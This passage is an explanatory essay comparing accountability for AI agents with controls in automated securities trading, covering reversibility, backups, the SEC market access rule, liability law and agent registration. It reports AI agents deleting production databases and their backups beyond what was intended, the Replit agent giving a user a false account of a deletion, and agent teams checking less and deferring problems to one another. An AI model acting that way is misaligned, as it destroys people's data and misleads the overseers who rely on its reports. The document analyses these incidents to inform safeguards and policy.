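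| Action | When a mistake usually shows | What somebody can undo |
|---|---|---|
| Changing code under version control, which keeps every earlier version | Within minutes, if tests cover it | The code, but not what it did while running |
| Deleting a database | When someone next needs it | Everything up to the last surviving backup |
| Sending an email | When the recipient replies or complains | Nothing, though a correction may help |
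| Disclosing a password | Possibly never | Further access, but not what an intruder has already read |
| Writing a contract clause | In a dispute months or years later | The wording, if the other side agrees |

Anthropic found that only 0.8% of the agent actions it studied seemed irreversible, but a reversible mistake is still harmful if nobody notices it.

Reid and colleagues call software the exception, because programs can check its outputs and its errors surface quickly. Checking legal work takes a qualified person. Long-term planning has no correct answer to compare a plan with, and early errors compound with each later step.

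When results come slowly, small mistakes can add up to serious harm. Suppose an agent drafts 40 contracts a day with the same faulty clause, and nobody notices for 125 working days. By then, 5,000 contracts contain the clause. Each can be corrected, but the company would have to persuade thousands of customers to sign again.

Trading firms also get their results from a source that the program doesn't write. A price feed can fail, as Citigroup's did, but it doesn't depend on the program's account of its work. But an agent's user often learns what happened from the agent itself. In July 2025 the programming agent Replit told a user that it had deleted a database. This turned out to be wrong, and the user later said he should have challenged it, according to Fortune (2025).

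### Two deleted databases

In early 2026 the engineer Alexey Grigorev asked Claude Code to help move a website to Amazon's cloud service. Claude Code ran a command that erased the live system of a second site, DataTalks.Club, including a database with years of course records, as he describes in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*. Because of a setup mistake on a new laptop, the software failed to distinguish real systems from duplicates that were safe to delete, according to Fortune (2026).

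The command also deleted the snapshots Grigorev relied on as backups. Tom's Hardware adds that Claude had advised against putting both sites on the same infrastructure, but he thought keeping them apart wasn't worth the trouble or expense. Amazon's support team helped him restore the data within about a day.

Jer Crane's company, PocketOS, makes software that car rental firms use for reservations and payments. In April 2026, a Cursor agent running Claude Opus 4.6 deleted PocketOS's live database and the backups stored with it by sending one request to Railway, PocketOS's hosting company. Crane describes this in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. The agent had been working on a test system, but its credentials also gave it access to the live one. Railway's software did not ask for confirmation, according to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database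 (and its backups)*.

An AI coding agent deleted PocketOS's database in nine seconds, and the outage lasted 30 hours, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. PocketOS began rebuilding its records by hand, but PC Gamer reports that the incident ended well thanks to Railway.

A loss limit or a cap on the number of requests would not have prevented either deletion, because one command was enough. Both companies had backups, but the agents could delete them along with the originals. Recovery depended on a hosting company that had its own way to restore the data. A trading program can't interfere with the cancellation of its trades, because the exchange and the clearing house control that process.

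### Delays, stages and backups

Companies can make more of their agents' actions reversible, most simply by delaying them. Software could hold each outgoing email for ten minutes, for example, so that someone can stop it. But a delay helps only if a person or a program catches the mistake in time, and ten minutes would not have been enough for NYSE's staff. Delays also slow the work. An agent that has to send a supplier six emails, one after another, to arrange a delivery would finish an hour later.

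A company could delay riskier actions for longer. For example, it could hold a payment to a new supplier overnight but send a note to a colleague immediately. If a person has to read everything during the delay, though, the company has brought back per-decision review.

Staged execution limits how far a repeated mistake can spread. Suppose an agent has 10,000 letters to send and starts with 100, which staff read before the rest go out. If 2% of the letters are wrong, the first batch has an 87% chance of containing at least one. If only 0.1% are wrong, the chance falls to about 10%, and the remaining letters will probably go out with about ten mistakes.

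Software can also delete a file in stages, hiding it from users at first and erasing it only after 30 days. This would have helped Grigorev and Crane, provided their agents couldn't skip the wait. But the company pays for the extra storage and may keep personal data that a customer has asked it to erase.

Backups need to be in a separate account that the agent can't reach, and they restore only what existed when they were made. If a car rental firm backs up its bookings at midnight and an agent deletes them at four in the afternoon, the firm loses 16 hours of bookings, or 800 at 50 an hour. Those customers still have their confirmations, but the restored system lists their cars as available and may rent them to someone else.

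## A licensed firm answerable for each order

In US share trading, the law settles in advance who is responsible for an order sent by a program. It is the broker whose identifier is on the order, whoever wrote the program. This may be why firms could stop reviewing orders, since a firm that pays for its programs' mistakes has a good reason to build automatic controls. But responsibility did not always lead to controls, because some brokers who already had it checked nothing.

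### Responsible brokers without controls

By 2010 some brokers let customers send orders straight to an exchange under the broker's identifier. In the most extreme version, called naked access, nobody checked the orders first, and the broker might not know what its customers were trading. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) explains that the broker was still legally responsible for all of this trading.

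The SEC gives the example of a faulty program that sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If nobody notices for two minutes, the program sends 120,000 orders worth $720 million. A broker could have blocked them, but checks take time, and fast traders had a reason to prefer a broker that didn't slow them down. A broker that ran the checks would probably lose those customers in order to guard against an unlikely disaster. Some brokers instead accepted their customers' assurances that they had their own controls.

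So the broker was liable for its customers' orders but did not check them. Other brokers did check, and some probably did so because they would have had to pay for the mistakes, but liability was not enough to make every broker do it.

The SEC proposed a ban on naked access in January 2010, more than three months before the Flash Crash, and adopted it that November.

### What Rule 15c3-5 requires

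The ban is part of the market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, which applies to brokers that can trade directly on an exchange or a private trading venue, whether for themselves or for customers. It also applies to brokers that run a private venue and give customers who aren't brokers direct access to it. The rule doesn't apply to a hedge fund that trades through a broker, so the broker has to control the fund's orders.

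The first set of checks is financial. The broker's software must reject an order before it reaches the exchange if it would take the customer past a pre-set credit or capital limit or looks like an error.

The second set is regulatory. The broker's controls must stop orders in anything the customer may not trade, and orders that break laws that apply before an order goes out. For example, a broker that accepts an order to sell shares short, which means selling borrowed shares, must have borrowed them or have reasonable grounds to think it can. The broker must also keep unauthorised people off its systems and send its surveillance staff immediate reports of completed trades.

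The broker must keep exclusive control of all these checks, except that it can assign specific regulatory checks to a customer that is itself a registered broker and knows the ultimate trader better. It can do so only under a written contract and after a thorough investigation.

Finally, the broker has to review its controls at least once a year, and its chief executive has to certify that they comply with the rule. The certificate means little if the review is poor. The SEC (2013) found that when Knight Capital reviewed its controls before its 2012 disaster, it mostly listed them and confirmed that they worked. It didn't give enough thought to what would happen if the software that routed orders malfunctioned. In that year's certificate, the chief executive didn't state that the controls complied with the rule.

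### Naming people and programs

Other rules connect a program to particular people. In the US, FINRA requires anyone primarily responsible for designing, developing or significantly modifying a trading algorithm to register and pass an exam for securities traders, under a rule change the SEC approved in 2016. The same applies to whoever supervises that work day to day. The person who writes the program should therefore know roughly as much trading law as the trader it replaces.

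EU rules require a firm that trades on an exchange to flag algorithmic orders in its order records. The firm also has to give one code for the person or program that made the investment decision and another for the one that carried it out. Suppose one program decides to buy 500 shares and a second program chooses when to send the order. If the second program malfunctions, an investigator can pick out every order it handled, including those that began with other programs. The firm has to use each code consistently and can't give it to a different algorithm later. The codes identify the firm and program to investigate, but they don't explain why the program did something.

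In Britain, regulators can personally penalise a senior manager if the firm breaks a rule in the manager's area and the manager didn't take reasonable steps to prevent it. Firms must also certify each year that the people who approve trading algorithms are fit to do so. Regulators have penalised technology managers under these rules, though not often. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority fined the former chief information officer of TSB, a bank, £81,620 over a botched computer migration that had locked customers out of their accounts. The bank had already paid £48.65 million in fines.

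Brunnermeier objects that a signature adds little control if the signer can't judge the decision. That applies to managers too, but a manager can spend weeks on tests and questions before approving a program's release, far longer than a trader has to approve a single order.

### Fines and losses

The SEC's case against Knight was its first under the market access rule. In 45 minutes, Knight's faulty router sent more than 4 million orders while processing 212 customer orders. Staff had received 97 automated emails identifying an error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. The SEC puts Knight's eventual loss at more than $460 million.

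Goldman Sachs made a similar mistake with options in August 2013. A configuration error turned provisional orders into live ones and priced them all at $1, according to the SEC (2015). Automatic blocks stopped the messages when they came too fast, but an employee lifted several of the blocks. Goldman lost $38 million, and could have lost $500 million if the exchanges hadn't cancelled or repriced many of the trades, according to The Star's *Goldman settles SEC charges over 2013 trading incident* (2015).

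*The Failure of Liability in Modern Markets* (Yadav, 2016) recounts how Morgan Stanley let a rogue trader deal in about $525 million of shares in one day, more than $300 million over the limit. Wedbush, a Los Angeles broker, left many of its customers in charge of the checks on their own trading, though it had no single disaster.

| Firm | Loss or amount of trading | SEC penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Knight Capital | Lost more than $460 million | $12 million |
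| Goldman Sachs | Lost $38 million | $7 million |
| Morgan Stanley | About $525 million of trades in a day | $4 million |
| Wedbush | About 10 billion shares a month | $2.44 million |

Citigroup's fines were unusual in exceeding what the bank lost on the trades. Knight's penalty was about 2.6% of its loss and Goldman's about 18%. For both firms, the trading loss was a much stronger reason to install good controls than the fine, and no regulator had to impose it. Yet even the prospect of losing hundreds of millions of dollars hadn't led Knight to connect the account that received the trades to its automatic limits.

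A broker whose customers trade without an accident doesn't have that reason. Wedbush's 50 or so direct-access customers traded about 180 billion shares over 18 months, so its penalty was roughly $14 per million shares. The division that served them was the most profitable part of its parent company, according to the SEC (2014), and two of the executives responsible earned bonuses of $310,000 and $105,000 that depended partly on its profits.

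Wedbush itself had told the SEC in 2009 that this kind of access "requires the highest level of due diligence, oversight and controls". But 80% of these customers used trading software that Wedbush didn't own, and many could change or switch off the checks in it. Wedbush collected emails from the software's suppliers falsely stating that Wedbush had exclusive control. The SEC (2014) later announced that Wedbush had settled and admitted wrongdoing.

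Many penalties are smaller still. FX News Group's *Nasdaq Texas fines TD Securities (USA) LLC for alleged rule violations* reports a fine of $85,000, partly because the firm had no adequate system until July 2025 for reviewing cases where its traders overrode warnings.

### Yadav's case against relying on liability

Yadav, a law professor at Vanderbilt University, argues that small fines are only part of the problem. The law can punish a firm for intending harm, for being careless (negligence) or simply for causing harm (strict liability), and she thinks all three standards work badly when programs do the trading.

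Intent is hard to prove because disruptive behaviour can be a side effect of an ordinary strategy. In one reported case, Citadel Securities sent 65,000 orders for 100 shares of a casino company in under a minute and cancelled every one. Citadel said such bursts were errors, and regulators accepted this.

Carelessness is hard to prove because firms have to write their programs before anyone knows what the market will do, and even a careful firm will sometimes guess wrong. If regulators excuse such errors, careless firms can pass as careful ones, and if they punish every error, they punish careful firms too. Investigations are also slow. The SEC took more than fourteen months to establish its case against Knight, reportedly with the help of a whistleblower, and five years to settle with another firm, Athena Capital Research, over manipulation in 2009.

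Strict liability removes the need to prove fault but assumes that a firm can estimate the harm it might do. A toymaker that expects 5% of its toys to be defective can set money aside. A trading firm can't easily do the same, because errors spread between linked markets. In the half-hour after Knight's router failed, three exchanges handled $11.8 billion more trading than the day before, while activity on Nasdaq fell. Working out what that cost everybody else would be very difficult.

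The harm can also be more than the firm is able to pay, which distorts its choices:

expected cost to the firm = chance of harm × the smaller of (the harm, what the firm can pay)

Suppose a firm with $50 million can choose between two programs. The careful one earns $5 million a year and has a 1% chance each year of causing $1 billion of harm. The risky one earns $15 million and has a 3% chance. The expected harm is $10 million a year from the careful program and $30 million from the risky one, more than either earns. But the firm can't lose more than its $50 million, so its own expected loss is only $0.5 million a year with the careful program and $1.5 million with the risky one. It will therefore choose the risky program, expecting to keep $13.5 million a year instead of $4.5 million. Raising the damages to $2 billion wouldn't change its decision.

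Yadav proposes that an exchange pay when a trader on it causes a disruption and can't cover the losses. Exchanges see trouble first and can halt trading, but they earn fees from the firms they police. Having to pay would give them a reason to be stricter. But they would presumably pass some of the cost on to all their members, including the careful ones.

### Controls before the harm

The best reply to Yadav is that trading's rules don't depend much on compensation. A broker breaks the market access rule by lacking adequate controls, whether or not anything goes wrong. The SEC doesn't have to prove intent, trace the harm through several exchanges or find someone able to pay for it. It penalised Goldman partly for calculating its use of capital only every 30 minutes and having no automatic way to stop orders once the firm passed its limit, a weakness unrelated to the options error.

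The limits also partly address the problem of firms that can't pay. If a broker has $50 million and caps a fund's exposure at $10 million, the fund's mistakes are unlikely to bankrupt the broker. But the limits don't prevent crashes in which every firm stays within them.

Yadav already takes the rule into account. She classes it as a negligence rule because the controls only have to be "reasonably designed", which leaves room for argument. Although the SEC can act before any harm occurs, it often hasn't. Its first case came more than two years after brokers had to comply, and it followed one of the most expensive software failures in trading history. The reply to Yadav is therefore convincing about what firms have to build, but less convincing about whether anyone checks that they have.

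The licence seems to have mattered at least as much as liability in producing the controls, because the SEC knew who the brokers were, could tell them what to install and could stop them from doing business if they refused.

### Four parties and one broken website

No single firm answers for a general agent the way a broker answers for an order. Suppose a woman asks an agent to find her a flat. A start-up runs the agent, using a model from a large AI company, and the agent hires a second firm's agent to check the listings. The second agent sends 50,000 requests in an hour to a small letting agency's website, which goes down for a day, and the agency loses $3,000 of business.

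The woman asked for something harmless. The start-up let its agent hire other agents without limiting what they could do, the second firm's agent sent the requests, and the AI company's model wrote the instructions that led to those requests. All four contributed, and each has a plausible reason to blame someone else. The letting agency may see only that the requests came from a cloud company's computers, and finding out more could easily cost over $3,000.

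The EU's AI Act divides duties between the company that provides the model, the company that builds a system with it and the deployer, which uses the system. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that this works poorly for agents because each company lacks information that the others have. The system builder doesn't know how the model provider trained the model, and the model provider may not know which tools the builder connected to it. Gardhouse and colleagues think requiring providers to disclose more would not solve the problem. Most of the Act's duties also apply only to systems it classes as high-risk, which excludes many agents. In 2026 the EU postponed those duties until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system.

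Responsibility can also get lost among the agents. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan and colleagues, November 2026) found that teams of AI agents acted less safely than single agents, partly because each agent checked less and left problems to the others. Naming one agent as safety lead helped, but nobody can fine or sue an AI agent.

### Liability law in December 2026

The largest change in the law is the EU's new Product Liability Directive, which member states must put into national law by 9 December 2026. It covers products placed on the market after that date and treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person has to show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. If the technical evidence is too complex, a court can presume the defect or the causal link. If several companies are liable for the same harm, the injured person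 can claim the full amount from any of them, and the companies then divide the cost among themselves.

This would solve much of the letting agency's problem if the directive covered its loss. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property or the loss of data that they don't use professionally. A person could claim if a defective agent erased their family photographs, but PocketOS couldn't have claimed for its reservations database.

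The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to help people whose claims depend on proving fault. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused what the AI did. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and did so later that year. Claims like the letting agency's therefore still depend on each country's ordinary law.

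Under AB 316, a California law that took effect in January 2026, someone who developed, modified or used an AI system can no longer defend a claim by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The start-up couldn't use that defence in a Californian court, but it could still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that the second firm was mostly to blame.

Even without a special law, courts had begun to reject such excuses. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about refunds, rejecting the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The same year, a US federal judge allowed a job applicant to sue Workday, which supplies software for screening applications, on the theory that the company had acted as an agent of the employers who used its software. Suppliers as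 well as users may therefore have to answer for automated decisions.

A company that uses an AI agent will often be liable for harm the agent does, at least when the victim is its own customer. But AI agents have no equivalent of the broker, the one party that answers first. A legislature could give that role to the deployer, which would pay for harm done by its agent and by any other agents hired for the task, and then recover what it could from the other parties. This would be much simpler for victims but hard on small deployers, which can't inspect the model and might go bankrupt before recovering anything from its provider.

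### Registering agents

Nobody can make the deployer pay without knowing who it is. In futures markets, many of the people and firms that handle customers' trades must register, which identifies them and lets regulators check their backgrounds and require competence tests. In *Preparing Financial Regulation for the Second Machine Age*, Scopino (2015) argues that US law should extend registration to anyone who uses an automated trading system with direct access to a futures exchange, and that the systems and algorithms themselves should be identified too. In 2015 the CFTC, where he worked, proposed registering many such traders in the same package as its testing standards, but it later withdrew the whole package.

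Scopino's plan is practical for futures because an exchange can turn away anyone who hasn't registered. But a general agent can use most websites without permission. Registering every agent would also raise the question of what counts as an agent. A company might run 10,000 copies of an agent for an hour, each with slightly different instructions, and then delete them. One possible answer, based on the EU's trading codes, is to register the version of the program and record which company is running it.

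A label also has to be hard to fake. The start-up could use a secret key to sign each request its agent sends, and websites could check the signature against a public register. The letting agency would then know whom to contact, and could refuse unsigned requests or limit them to ten a minute. DeepMind's plan for a controlled market also links each agent to a legal owner. If most sites on the open web refused unsigned agents, people with good reasons to stay anonymous could not use agents there without identifying themselves. A scheme like car number plates would reduce this problem, because everyone could see an agent's number but the registrar would reveal the name behind it only to someone with a legal right to it.

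Wedbush shows how such a scheme could fail. Its name was on every order, but the orders came from thousands of traders whom the SEC called "essentially anonymous". Some traders had several IDs, and if one customer banned a trader, Wedbush had no way to stop that trader from returning through another customer. An agent registry would have the same weakness if a start-up could sign requests on behalf of users it had never identified.

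### Which part could come first

A licensed broker combines four things that general agents could have separately:

| | In US share trading | For general agents |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing | A regulator can suspend or expel the broker | Rarely needed, unless the work itself requires a licence |
| Traceability | Every order carries the broker's identifier | Separate logs at each company involved |
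| Capital | Brokers must hold a minimum amount | No general requirement |
| Liability | The broker answers for every order under its identifier | Contract, negligence and product law, with several possible defendants |

Traceability looks like the easiest to add. It needs no new theory of fault, and website operators could start asking for signatures without waiting for a legislature. It would also make existing liability law more useful to people like the letting agency's owner. It would work best when an honest company had made a mistake, since a criminal would send unsigned requests or steal somebody's key.

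Licensing every user of a general agent would be out of proportion to the risk, because most of them want help with emails and shopping. Licensing makes more sense for companies that run agents for thousands of customers, or whose agents move large sums. A regulator could also tell these companies which controls to install, as it can with brokers.

Capital requirements would be harder to set, because nobody knows how much harm to expect. A start-up with $20,000 in the bank can run an agent that could delete a customer's records worth millions. Lawmakers could require such companies to carry insurance, and an insurer would want to know about spending limits and separate backups before setting a price. The insurer would have to test the answers, since Wedbush had emails confirming that its controls were in order when they were not.
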